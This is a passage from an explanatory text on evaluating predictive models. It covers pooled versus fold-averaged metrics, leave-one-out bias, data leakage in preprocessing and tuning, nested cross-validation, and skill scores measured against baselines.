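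**F1** combines the share of actual positives that the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of positives found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of positives missed.

| | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 = 66.7% |
| Fold 2 | 36 | 9 | 9 | 72/90 = 80.0% |
| Pooled | 37 | 10 | 9 | 74/93 = 79.6% |

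The first fold contains only one positive case, yet it counts for half of the fold-averaged F1. Weighting the folds by size gives 78.7%, which still differs from the pooled 79.6% because F1 is a ratio. Baygin and colleagues warn that switching between fold averaging and pooling without saying so can change a figure by more than a proposed new algorithm does.

### Why pooled leave-one-out is biased

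AUC needs at least one positive and one negative case, so it is undefined for a fold with a single case. Leave-one-out cross-validation therefore requires pooling the predictions from all folds to calculate AUC, and the result can be far too low.

The bias follows from simple arithmetic. Let N cases have answers with mean μ. Removing case j, whose answer is y(j), leaves a training mean of

m(j) = (Nμ − y(j)) / (N − 1).

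Subtracting μ gives

m(j) − μ = −(y(j) − μ) / (N − 1).

Removing a case from the training set always moves the training mean away from the answer the model has to predict. For example, removing a case with a high answer lowers the mean.

In leave-one-out cross-validation, a model that ignores its inputs and predicts the training mean can have a pooled AUC of 0. For example, take a dataset of ten cases, four positive (1) and six negative (0). When a positive is left out, three of the nine training cases are positive, so the model predicts 0.333. When a negative is left out, four of the nine are positive, so it predicts 0.444. Every positive case therefore scores below every negative one. On new cases, each of the ten fitted models would give every case the same score and have an AUC of 0.5.

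The same calculation works for R². The error on case j is

y(j) − m(j) = N / (N − 1) × (y(j) − μ),

so the squared errors sum to (N / (N − 1))² times the total squared distance from the mean. This gives

R² = 1 − (N / (N − 1))².

For N = 10 that is 1 − 100/81 = −0.235, and for N = 100 it is −0.020.

Some of the −0.235 is a real loss of accuracy from estimating the mean with only nine cases. When those cases are random, the expected squared error on new cases is 10/9 of the population variance, so R² on a very large test set would average about −0.11. The rest comes from the denominator of R², which is calculated from distances to the mean of the same ten cases and so understates the population variance by a tenth on average. The leave-one-out mean squared error is an unbiased estimate of the error of models trained on nine cases. R² would be exactly 0 if the evaluator replaced the denominator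 with the squared errors of a baseline that also predicts each case from the mean of the other nine.

Scores that average over single cases can still be badly wrong for a particular dataset. Suppose a model always predicts the more common class in its training data, and it is tested by leave-one-out on five positives and five negatives. Leaving out any case makes the opposite class more common, so the model is wrong all ten times. With six positives and four negatives, the same model scores 60%. If half the population is positive, these errors cancel over many random datasets and the average is the correct 50%, but someone who has only the balanced dataset gets a score of 0%.

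### How large the bias is

Real models use their inputs, so they are less extreme than a model that predicts the training mean, but many still pull uncertain predictions towards that mean. A penalty on large coefficients strengthens the pull. In an example from *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias…*, Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) assigned 5 positive labels at random among 20 cases with one input. The leave-one-out AUC was 0.17 for ordinary logistic regression and 0 for ridge logistic regression, which penalizes large coefficients.

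In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) call this effect distributional bias and measure it on larger random datasets. Each case had 20 random inputs and a label unrelated to them, so an unbiased evaluation would give an average AUC of 0.5. Penalized logistic regression averaged 0.23. A random forest and a nearest-neighbour model, which pulled their predictions less strongly towards the mean, both scored 0.48.

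They then corrected the bias by rebalancing the training data (explained below) and compared the results on random and real data.

| Data | Model | Leave-one-out AUC | Rebalanced AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Logistic regression | 0.23 | about 0.50 |
| 49 public datasets, median | Logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| The same, two summary inputs only, median | Logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.77 |
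| Preterm birth | Logistic regression | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Side effects of cancer immunotherapy | Logistic regression | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome | Gradient boosting | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome | XGBoost | 0.796 | 0.817 |

The last four rows are from repeats of published medical analyses, and their gains of 0.005 to 0.021 are much smaller than the difference between the medians for the public datasets. Austin and colleagues had cut each public dataset to 50 cases, which makes the shift in the training mean larger. The change in AUC also varied widely among datasets. It was tiny where the model was nearly perfect, but on several harder datasets leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0, while no rebalanced AUC fell below 0.4. Readers therefore cannot correct a published leave-one-out AUC by adding 0.07.

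The true AUC is usually unknown for real data, so a higher estimate isn't necessarily closer to it. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, used 85,876 small volumes from prostate scans, each labelled as tumour or healthy tissue. They repeatedly drew 30 for cross-validation and measured the true AUC almost exactly on the rest. With ridge regression, leave-one-out gave an AUC well below the true one, which confirms that the bias also occurs in real data.

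The bias does not always appear. In simulations by Montoya Perez and colleagues, it disappeared for ridge regression when there were 1,000 inputs instead of 10. Austin and colleagues found a larger bias when the inputs carried less information about the labels. The bias was small for regression on 19 real datasets, where the median R² was 0.44 with and without rebalancing. When the models received only two summary inputs, rebalancing raised the median R² from 0.15 to 0.17.

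The bias depends on the model, so it can also reverse a comparison between models. Geroldinger and colleagues predicted diabetes from waist-hip ratio and gender in 198 people, 29 of whom had the disease. Leave-one-out gave an AUC of 0.54 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.468 for ridge regression, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The other resampling methods they tried gave the two models similar scores. In their simulations, leave-one-out understated the AUC of ridge regression by up to 0.274, about four times as much as for ordinary logistic regression in the same setting. Leave-one-out estimates of the Brier score, which is an average over single cases, were nearly unbiased.

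The same distortion affects the choice of penalty strength when it is based on a leave-one-out AUC. In the immunotherapy data, leave-one-out led to a much weaker penalty than the rebalanced version did. With very strong penalties, the leave-one-out AUC was 0, even though some of those penalties were among the best after rebalancing.

### Ways to remove the bias

To rebalance the training set, the evaluator drops one random training case from the opposite class each time a case is left out for testing. In the example with four positives and six negatives, this always leaves three positives and five negatives, so the training mean is always 3/8 and no longer depends on the test label.

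Dropping an extra case to rebalance the training set leaves each model with one fewer training case, which matters most for rare classes. With five positives among 100 cases, every model trains on only four of them. The result also depends slightly on which cases the evaluator drops. In regression, there may be no case whose removal restores the mean exactly, so Austin and colleagues drop the one that brings the training mean closest to the overall mean without passing it. This reduced the bias in R² on random data but did not remove it.

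Austin and colleagues warn against correcting ordinary leave-one-out by rescaling each prediction using the same model's predictions on its training data. The rescaling worked for logistic regression, but for a model that copies the label of the single nearest case, it produced AUCs above 0.8 on random data when one class was rare.

Exact stratification removes the bias by giving every fold, and therefore every training set, the same class mix. Austin and colleagues tested this on random data with five cases per fold. When 20% of cases were positive, each fold could hold exactly one positive case, and the average AUC was 0.50. When 10% were positive, each fold would have needed half a positive case, and the AUC stayed below 0.45. Exact stratification therefore requires the number of cases in each class to be divisible by the number of folds.

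Larger folds reduce the bias when exact stratification is impossible. Austin and colleagues measured this effect using a model that predicts minus the training mean, so that the bias raises its AUC. On unstratified random data, the model's pooled AUC was 1 for leave-one-out, 0.76 for folds of four with balanced classes, and about 0.55 for folds of 100 in datasets of 250 to 300 cases. By symmetry, a model that predicts the training mean would score 0, 0.24 and 0.45. An unstratified three-fold split can therefore still lower a pooled AUC slightly.

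**Leave-pair-out cross-validation** holds out one positive and one negative case at a time, fits a model on the rest, and checks whether the positive case scores higher. The AUC estimate is the share of pairs in which it does. Both scores in a pair come from the same model, so a shift in the training mean moves them equally. In the prostate data, the estimates were close to the true AUC except for ridge regression with very unequal class sizes.

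The main drawback of leave-pair-out cross-validation is computing time, since it needs one fit for every pair of a positive and a negative. It also doesn't rank all the cases, so an evaluator can't draw a ROC curve, which shows how many positives a model finds at each rate of false alarms. Montoya Perez and colleagues produce a full ranking with a tournament. They hold out every possible pair, including pairs from the same class, and rank the cases by how many comparisons each one wins. The tournament's estimates were about as accurate as those from leave-pair-out with ridge regression but slightly too low for a nearest-neighbour model on simulated data.

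The table compares the costs for 100 cases, half of them positive, leaving out the final fit.

| Method | Models to fit | Training cases per model |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified ten-fold | 10 | 90 |
| Stratified ten-fold, 20 repetitions | 200 | 90 |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 99 |
| Rebalanced leave-one-out | 100 | 98 |
| Leave-pair-out | 2,500 | 98 |
| Tournament leave-pair-out | 4,950 | 98 |

For most datasets, repeated ten-fold cross-validation probably offers the best balance between accuracy and computation. In *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014) compared the methods on two clinical datasets. Ten-fold with 20 repetitions and leave-pair-out both gave unbiased AUCs with similar errors, while leave-one-out was biased and less accurate. A single run of ten-fold was also unbiased, but had larger errors than the repeated version in one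 dataset. Leave-pair-out is more useful when one class has too few cases to put several in each fold.

### When to pool

For metrics that average over single cases, such as MAE, pooling is the simplest choice and weights every case equally. Pooling also makes sense for RMSE if readers will compare the figure with a held-out RMSE, which averages all the squared errors before taking the root.

Pooling avoids the unstable R² and F1 scores that small folds can produce, such as those behind the average R² of −12.2 in the ship-fuel study. But a pooled R² can be high just because the folds differ from one another, as in the invented example above, so an evaluator whose folds are sites or regions should look at both the pooled and per-fold scores.

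Averaging the folds' errors is better than pooling when each fold represents a unit that should count equally. If each fold is a hospital, and one supplies 900 patients while nine others supply 100 each, the large hospital gets half of the weight in the pooled error. That figure is the expected error for a randomly chosen patient in the dataset, so estimating the error at a randomly chosen hospital requires the average over hospitals.

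Sources disagree on whether to calculate AUC from pooled out-of-fold scores. Baygin and colleagues generally prefer a single ROC curve from the pooled scores because it is more transparent than an average of curves with different thresholds. Montoya Perez and colleagues consider pooling very risky because it compares scores from different models. In use, one final model scores everyone, so no such comparison occurs. With 50 positives and 50 negatives in ten stratified folds, only 250 of the 2,500 positive-negative pairs lie within a fold, so 90% of the pooled AUC comes from comparisons between models.

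Averaging also has a weakness, because an AUC based on 25 pairs per fold is noisy and a fold without positives has no AUC. With large, stratified folds, the two methods should usually agree closely, so pooling does little harm. With small folds or unequal class mixes, Montoya Perez and colleagues' objection is stronger, and repeated cross-validation with averaging, or leave-pair-out, is safer.

### Why an out-of-fold figure can't replace a held-out or chronological one

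Out-of-fold predictions come from k different models, though they look like one model's output on a test set. Suppose one team reports a five-fold error of 0.091 and another reports a held-out error of 0.086 on the same kind of data. The second team may have a better method, or it may have trained the same method on more cases. In the ScienceQA example above, training on about 13 cases instead of 16 would account for the whole difference. A fair comparison requires knowing how many training cases were used for each figure, and the number of folds alone doesn't give that.

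Cross-validated error can be higher or lower than the error from a chronological split. It was much lower in the six-case rainfall example but higher in the three-day temperature forecasts.

Using more folds or repetitions would not close the gap between the two figures, because the test cases would still come from the same period as the training cases. The benchmark-prediction errors measured by Ok and colleagues have this limit too. Their 30 splits were random, so the error of 0.062 for ScienceQA applies to another AI model from the same mix of releases. To estimate the error for next year's AI models, an evaluator would have to train the predictor on older releases and test it on newer ones.

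## Preparing data and choosing models without using the test data

A test set is untouched only if every step that learns from data uses the training part alone. These steps include fitting the model, filling missing values with a column's average, and picking the best of twenty settings. Together they form the pipeline, and an evaluator who cross-validates has to rerun the whole pipeline for each fold.

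Suppose a column holds 10, 12 and 14 in the training set and 40 in the test set, and the evaluator centres it by subtracting the mean. Subtracting the training mean, 12, turns the test value into 28. Subtracting the mean of all four values, 19, would turn the training values into −9, −7 and −5, so the model would be trained on inputs that depend on the test case. A fixed conversion, such as inches to centimetres, uses nothing estimated from the data and can safely come before the split.

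### The pipeline in order

The middle column below follows the rules that Baygin and colleagues give for each step. The last column shows how much the average AUC changed when Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, used the test data in that step. A configuration is one combination of model and settings.

| Step | Correct procedure | Change in AUC if done wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Handling duplicates | Remove them before the split, or keep all copies on one side | +0.013 to +0.026 with 10% duplicates, in flexible models |
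| Removing outliers | Learn the rule from the training part | About 0 |
| Filling gaps | Learn the fill values from the training part | Not measured |
| Scaling | Learn the mean and spread from the training part | 0.000 |
| Merging inputs into fewer (PCA) | Learn the combinations from the training part | +0.001 |
| Replacing a category by its average outcome | Average over the training part | +0.021 |
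| Selecting features | Rank them on the training part | +0.001, or +0.018 with many features per case |
| Oversampling a rare class | Copy training cases only, after the split | +0.069 at 2,000 rows |
| Tuning | Compare configurations on validation data or inner folds | +0.040 for the best of ten |
| Early stopping | Watch the error on validation data | +0.008 |
| Calibrating probabilities | Fit the correction within the training part | +0.001 |
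| Choosing a random seed | Fix it in advance, or average over seeds | +0.045 or +0.016 for the best of ten |

The serious mistakes let test answers, or copies of test cases, into training. For example, if each postcode is replaced by its average outcome across all the data, a postcode that occurs only once is replaced by that case's own answer. Oversampling repeats cases of a rare class to give that class more weight in training. If the evaluator does this before splitting the data, copies of the same case end up in both training and test sets. SMOTE, which creates blends of similar cases instead of exact copies, was no safer in Roth's comparison on 777 datasets.

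The threshold that turns a probability into a yes or no should be chosen during tuning. The test cases should keep their natural class mix, because the model will be used on cases with that mix.

### What each mistake cost on 2,047 datasets

Roth collected 2,047 public two-class datasets, with medians of 1,901 rows and 18 input columns. For each dataset, Roth ran a clean and a leaky version of the same five-fold workflow, with the same folds and seed, and subtracted the clean AUC from the leaky one. Roth ran 28 core experiments, mostly with logistic regression and random forests, and a further one on dated records. Differences below 0.003 could come from the random forest's seed alone.

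Scaling on all the data made no measurable difference at the usual sizes and added only 0.005 when Roth cut the datasets to 50 rows. Doing scaling, category coding and PCA together on all the data lowered the AUC by 0.007. Roth concludes that textbooks put the most emphasis on the mistake that matters least. Still, refitting a scaler in each fold takes almost no extra work, so there is no reason to skip it.

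Duplicates inflated the scores of flexible models more than those of simpler ones, because flexible models can memorize individual cases. Roth reports the inflation as a standardized effect, the average change in AUC divided by its standard deviation across datasets. With 10% duplicates, the effect was 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.90 for random forests and 1.11 for unpruned decision trees. The gap in inflation between logistic regression and decision trees grew from 0.011 AUC at 5% duplicates to 0.064 at 30%.

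In the tuning experiment, Roth randomly drew some or all of 19 configurations and reported the one with the best test score. The clean version used one configuration picked at random. Compared with the clean version, the score was 0.022 higher for the best of five configurations, 0.040 higher for the best of ten and 0.044 higher for the best of all 19. The best of ten scored higher than the clean version on 92% of datasets.

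Some of the 0.040 gain would persist on new data, because picking the best of ten configurations usually finds a better model than picking at random. However, the leaky version also scored 0.021 lower with a single configuration, when there was nothing to choose. Roth attributes this to noise, but the average difference is about 25 standard errors below zero, so the two versions must differ in something besides the choice. A similar doubt applies to choosing among algorithms on the test set, which added 0.013 whether the pool held eleven algorithms or only one.

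The seed figures also need care, because Roth reports different gains from trying ten seeds and doesn't reconcile them. In one experiment, the best of ten seeds beat the average seed by 0.045. In another, ten seeds added 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed. For random forests, the gain kept growing with the number of seeds and reached 0.026 at 100.

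Roth then cut the same datasets to different sizes. This experiment used a different clean version of the tuning test, so only the trend in the results can be compared with the 0.040.

| Rows | Scaling | Tuning on test scores | Best of ten seeds | Oversampling before the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.005 | +0.115 | +0.137 | +0.247 |
| 500 | 0.000 | +0.049 | +0.060 | +0.109 |
| 2,000 | +0.001 | +0.053 | +0.059 | +0.069 |
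| 10,000 | 0.000 | +0.039 | +0.005 | – |

Roth treats the seed column as pure noise that shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, and uses it to estimate that about 90% of the tuning gain is false at 2,000 rows and 10% at 10,000. The column doesn't fit that rule well. The gain from seed choice should have halved between 500 and 2,000 rows, but it hardly changed. At 5,000 rows it should have been about 0.037, but it was 0.007. This sharp fall coincides with a switch from 239 datasets to the 152 that had at least 10,000 rows, so the size at which seed choice becomes harmless is uncertain. It seems plausible that most of the tuning gain at 10,000 rows is real, since chance differences between scores are small by then.

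Several smaller experiments complete the study:

- Combining four mistakes (scaling and feature selection on all data, duplicates, and tuning on the test set) inflated the AUC by less than the sum of their separate effects on 92% of datasets.
- Stacking, which trains a second model on the out-of-fold predictions of several others, did not inflate the score.
- Logistic regression and random forests swapped places on 31 of 100 datasets depending on which of six metrics Roth used, so choosing the metric after seeing the results is also a form of selection.

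### Dated records and error bars

A random split can hide a mistake that both versions of a workflow share. Roth therefore compared random folds with an expanding window on 129 datasets with time-related columns, after matching the training sizes. On the 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, random folds gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average than the expanding window. The difference was −0.006 on the 92 currency datasets, where past prices should predict little, and +0.002 on the 23 whose "time" columns recorded quantities such as hours worked per week.

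The average difference of 0.023 depends on very few datasets, and the difference was positive on only eight of the 14. The largest difference, for credit-card fraud, was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 on the full 284,000. The average therefore can't be used to estimate the difference for a particular forecasting problem.

Roth also checked the error bars that researchers usually attach to a cross-validated score. Suppose five folds give AUCs of 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.032. The usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by √5, which gives 0.79 to 0.85. Such intervals contained the AUC from a separate held-out half of the data only 55% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.78, the t-distribution value for five observations, raised this to 70%. In a further comparison, leaving out the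 division by √5, which widens the example interval to 0.76–0.88, raised it to about 87%.

The usual intervals are too narrow because the folds share most of their training data, so their five scores are not independent. But the 55% coverage probably exaggerates how narrow they are. The held-out half had about as many cases as the half used for cross-validation, so its AUC was about as uncertain. Even a perfect 95% interval would contain a second, equally precise estimate only about 83% of the time. This would also help explain why coverage was nearly the same, at 56–57%, for datasets of every size.

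### How far the study's results extend

Roth, the study's only author, also develops software meant to prevent these mistakes. The raw result files are not yet public. Roth split the datasets in half and found the same effects in both halves, so a few odd datasets can't be responsible. But both halves used the same code, so they would share any fault in the design, such as the offset in the tuning experiment.

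All the datasets are tables with two classes, mostly from academic benchmarks. Images, text and regression are missing, and Roth tested grouped records on only one dataset. The clean version is also an imperfect reference, because its score may be the best of several cross-validated models and its random folds can separate related rows. Roth therefore calls the measured effects lower bounds. That is reasonable for most of the experiments but not for tuning, where the random choice in the clean version increases the difference.

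### Many variables and few cases

Selecting features on all the data did little harm across 72 of Roth's ordinary datasets, adding 0.001. On 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten cases, it added 0.018 on average and up to 0.10.

The strongest of many chance correlations can be large. With 62 cases, the correlation between a useless feature and the answer has a standard error of about 0.13. Among 2,000 independent useless features, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.45, positive or negative. If the test cases were included when that correlation was calculated, the feature will seem to predict them too. With 1,901 cases and 18 such features, the strongest correlation would be about 0.05, too weak to mislead much.

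Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed this with measurements of 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 normal. They shuffled the labels 20 times, so that no gene could predict them, and used a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes) to discard the least useful genes step by step. When they chose the genes using all the samples and then ran leave-one-out cross-validation, the error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the selection in each round of ten-fold cross-validation, the error was 40–45%, as expected for random labels.

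With the real labels, the gap was smaller but still serious. A simple linear classifier had a leave-one-out error of 6.5% on the colon data when three genes were chosen using all the samples. When the genes were chosen again inside each fold, the error was about 15% with more than seven genes. On leukaemia samples, which are easier to classify, the two figures were 0% and about 5%.

Repeating the selection in each fold usually picks different genes, and with thousands of candidates the lists may share only a few. This is expected, and the cross-validated figure describes the method of choosing genes and fitting a classifier rather than any one list.

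Roth's small average and the gene-expression result are therefore compatible. An evaluator can judge the risk from the number of features tried and the number of independent cases. The number of features in the final model is a poor guide, since a model with only eight genes had an error of about 10% on shuffled labels.

### Why the best of several scores is too good

Choosing among configurations during tuning causes the same problem as choosing among features. Suppose ten configurations all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and an evaluator scores each on a separate set of 400 cases. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02. The highest of ten independent normal draws is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will be about 0.80 + 1.54 × 0.02 = 0.83. This overstates the chosen configuration's accuracy by about 0.03, although each score is unbiased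 on its own.

In practice, evaluators score all configurations on the same cases. An easy set of cases then raises every score without affecting the choice, so only chance differences between configurations can lead to a wrong one. If each pair of scores has correlation r, the inflation from picking the best score is √(1 − r) times what it would be for independent scores.

| Equally good configurations | Inflation, independent scores | Inflation, correlation 0.75 |
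|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.032 |

Going from ten to 100 configurations adds less inflation than going from one to ten. Using four times as many cases halves every figure in the table. The inflation also shrinks if one configuration is clearly better than the rest, because it would then score best without luck.

When a model is chosen for having the lowest estimated error, that estimate is very likely to be too low, even if only slightly. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, point out that if K equally good candidates have independent estimates, each with an even chance of falling below the true error, the lowest estimate is too low with probability 1 − (1/2)^K. For ten candidates, that is 99.9%.

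Varma and Simon used artificial data to measure how much tuning biases an error estimate. Each dataset had 40 cases in two equal classes and 6,000 random features, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. One method, shrunken centroids, assigns a case to the class with the nearer average and has a setting that controls how many features count. They chose the setting with the lowest ten-fold cross-validation error, which averaged 37.8% and was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets. For a support vector machine with two tuned settings, the lowest error averaged 41.7%. They had selected its features again for every case left out, so this bias came from tuning alone.

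Cawley and Talbot (2010) conclude in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as lack of bias, because a noisy criterion lets the search fit the noise. One way to reduce that variance is to repeat the inner cross-validation, reshuffling the data each time.

The bias shrinks as the sample grows. In simulations by Tsamardinos and colleagues, the best cross-validated accuracy was up to 0.17 too high in the smallest samples and nearly correct in the largest. When they tried 610 configurations on subsets of nine real datasets, the best AUC was too high with 100 cases or fewer but nearly unbiased with 500. *Improving the Robustness of Variable Selection and Predictive Performance* (2023) likewise reports that tuning inflates AUC most when the signal is weak or the sample is small.

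The error measured during tuning can even be too high, because the extra error from training on only part of the data can outweigh the effect of selection. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* (2014) shows both effects in models that predict the properties of chemicals. Leaving out 40% of the cases at a time gave an error that was too low, and leaving out 80% gave one that was too high. The two biases cancel somewhere between those fractions, but the exact point depends on the data and the search, so nobody can set it in advance.

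### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes the selection bias by treating tuning as part of fitting. An inner cross-validation chooses the configuration, and an outer one scores the result on cases that played no part in the choice. The evaluator:

1. Divides the data into outer folds, grouped by patient or site if necessary.
2. Sets one outer fold aside.
3. Divides the remaining data into inner folds, with the same grouping, and cross-validates every configuration on them. Scaling, feature selection and the other learned steps are part of each fit.
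4. Takes the configuration with the best inner score and refits the whole pipeline with it on all the data outside the outer fold.
5. Predicts the outer fold and stores the predictions.
6. Repeats steps 2 to 5 for the other outer folds and scores the stored predictions. This is the figure to publish.
7. Runs steps 3 and 4 on all the data to get the final model.

The inner scores are used only to choose a configuration. The chosen configuration may differ between outer folds, and this is not a fault, just as it wasn't for the gene lists. But if the choice changes a lot from fold to fold, the candidates probably can't be distinguished using these data.

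With K outer folds, J inner folds and C configurations, steps 1 to 6 require K × (J × C + 1) model fits. Ten outer folds, five inner folds and 20 configurations require 10 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 1,010 fits. Step 7 adds another 101, for a total of 1,111. Ordinary ten-fold tuning of the same 20 configurations requires 201 fits, including the final model.

The number of model fits grows quickly with the number of settings. Baygin and colleagues give the example of five settings with four values each, which make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations and require 51,210 fits before the final model. Trying 100 random combinations instead reduces this to 5,010 fits, though it may miss a narrow range of good values. Using the outer scores to shorten the list of candidates would bring the selection bias back.

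On Varma and Simon's random data, nested cross-validation of shrunken centroids gave an average error of 54.2%, much closer to the true 50% than the 37.8% from the cross-validation used for tuning. The excess over 50% probably comes from their leave-one-out outer loop, which pushes predictions towards the wrong class when the two classes are equal in size. Varma and Simon attribute it to training on 39 cases instead of 40, but training size can't explain it, because the true error on random data is 50% however many cases are used.

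Tsamardinos and colleagues offer a correction that takes less computation because it needs no extra model fits. The evaluator runs ordinary cross-validation once and keeps a table of out-of-fold predictions, with a row for each case and a column for each configuration. The evaluator then draws as many rows as there are cases, with replacement, chooses the configuration that does best on them, and scores it on the rows not drawn. The corrected figure is the average score over several hundred draws.

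In their simulations, this correction understated accuracy slightly more than nested cross-validation did, by 0.013 on average and 0.034 with 20 cases. It is a good choice when fitting models takes a lot of computation. When used with AUC, it has the same weakness as other pooled scores.

### When a single test set is enough

An evaluator with plenty of data can skip the outer loop. Baygin and colleagues consider one test set sufficient if it is large and representative, the evaluator has fixed every choice before looking at it, and nobody uses it twice. Tuning can then use ordinary cross-validation on the remaining data. Nesting also adds nothing if the team fixed the features, settings and threshold before seeing the data.

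The size of the test set depends on the precision needed. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.09 with 20 test cases, 0.04 with 100 and 0.013 with 1,000. Nested cross-validation is therefore the better choice for a team with only 100 patients. A team with 50,000 independent cases can set aside 10,000 for testing and avoid hundreds of extra model fits.

A team that adjusts the threshold after seeing a poor test score needs a new test set for the published figure.

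### Why tuned and nested scores can't be compared directly

*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014) notes a tendency to report the cross-validation error of the winning model as its performance. That error is measured on the same cases used to choose the model's configuration, whereas nested cross-validation measures error on cases kept out of that choice. Both figures come from out-of-fold predictions, and a paper reporting either one may simply call its method "ten-fold cross-validation".

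On Varma and Simon's random data, the tuned error of shrunken centroids was about 38% and the nested error about 54%. If one paper reported the first figure and another the second, a reader would think the first paper had a much better method, even though both used the same method and it cannot predict anything from random data.

No standard correction can convert one score into the other. The inflation in the tuned score depends on how many configurations the team tried, how closely their scores were correlated, how much their true performance differed and how many cases there were. Papers rarely give the correlation, and teams may not count configurations they abandoned early. With thousands of cases and a handful of configurations, the two kinds of score should be close, and a large difference between papers probably has another cause. With 100 cases and hundreds of configurations, a lead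 of several hundredths for the tuned score is no evidence of a better predictor. Comparing the methods requires rerunning the tuned one in a nested design or applying the bootstrap correction to its stored predictions for every configuration.

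## Judging an error against the difficulty of the test set

Whether a mean absolute error (MAE) is good depends on how much the ages in the test set vary. Suppose one model has an MAE of 5 years on people spread evenly from 20 to 80, and another has an MAE of 3 years on people spread evenly from 60 to 70. Guessing 50 for everyone in the first group would give an MAE of 15 years, and guessing 65 for everyone in the second would give 2.5. The first model's error is therefore a third of the error from guessing, while the second model does worse than guessing despite its lower MAE.

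The skill score puts this comparison into one number:

skill = 1 − (error of the model / error of the baseline).

As with R², a score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model does no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it does worse. The two age models score 1 − 5/15 = 0.67 and 1 − 3/2.5 = −0.2.

A skill score still depends on the test set. If the first model misses by 5 years at every age, its skill falls from 0.67 on the wide group to 1 − 5/2.5 = −1 on the narrow one. The second model would then be more accurate for people in their sixties, despite its negative score.

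### Age range in brain-age studies

Researchers who estimate age from brain scans have repeatedly run into this problem. They treat the gap between a person's predicted and true age as a possible marker of brain health, and often compare models by MAE. In *Mind the gap*, De Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022) ran the same algorithm with ten-fold cross-validation on two collections of scans.

| | UK Biobank | Cam-CAN |
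|---|---|---|
| People | 37,156 | 622 |
| Ages | 45–82 | 18–87 |
| Standard deviation of age | 7.5 years | 18.4 years |
| MAE | 4.14 years | 7.40 years |
| RMSE | 5.17 years | 9.13 years |
| R² | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The UK Biobank model has the lower MAE, but the Cam-CAN model has the higher R², although it was trained on far fewer people. The RMSE is 69% of the standard deviation of age in UK Biobank and 50% in Cam-CAN, so the Cam-CAN model improves more on guessing the mean age for everyone. De Lange and colleagues conclude that none of these metrics can be compared directly across studies.

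Researchers partly allow for this by using different standards for different groups. *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* (2026) gives the conventional thresholds as an MAE below 5 years for adults spanning several decades and below 2 years for adolescents. In *Current challenges and future directions for brain age prediction*, Whitmore and Beck (2025) compare an MAE of 0.35 years at ages 9–14 with one of 3.5 years at ages 40–87. Each is about 7% of its group's age range. Whitmore and Beck advise reporting the test set's age range beside the MAE.

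The age range alone can mislead when ages cluster. If UK Biobank's ages were spread evenly over their 37 years, guessing the middle age would miss by 37/4 = 9.3 years on average. The standard deviation of 7.5 years suggests that guessing the mean misses by only about 6. An MAE of 4.14 years gives a skill of 0.55 against a baseline error of 9.3 but only about 0.3 against 6, so authors should also report the standard deviation or, better, the baseline's error.

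### What the choice of baseline does

The invented example below scores one temperature model against three baselines: the training mean, the previous month's temperature and the seasonal average.

| Month | True (°C) | Model | Training mean | Last value | Seasonal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| April | 9 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| July | 18 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 17 |
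| October | 11 | 12 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| MAE | | 1.25 | 4.25 | 2.75 | 1.00 |
| Model's skill | | | 0.71 | 0.55 | −0.25 |

The model looks excellent against the training mean only because that baseline ignores the seasons. The most informative baseline is the best simple forecast a user could make without the model. For monthly rain or temperature, that is usually the seasonal average, which is why *RainCheck* used it. For a quantity that changes slowly, it is usually the last value. In the intensive-care study, copying yesterday's answers beat the neural network. The network's skill under the random split, calculated from the two error rates, was 1 − 6.6/3.8 = −0.74.

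The best constant prediction also depends on the metric. The mean minimizes squared error, but the median minimizes absolute error. If five days have 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 mm of rain, always predicting the mean of 2 mm gives an MAE of 3.2 mm, while predicting the median of 0 mm gives 2.0 mm. A model with an MAE of 2.4 mm is therefore more accurate than the mean but less accurate than the median.

Skill scores based on different metrics aren't interchangeable either. Relative to predicting the mean, Cam-CAN's skill is 0.50 if calculated from RMSE and 0.75 (the R² in the table above) if calculated from squared error.

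### Predicting benchmark scores from descriptions

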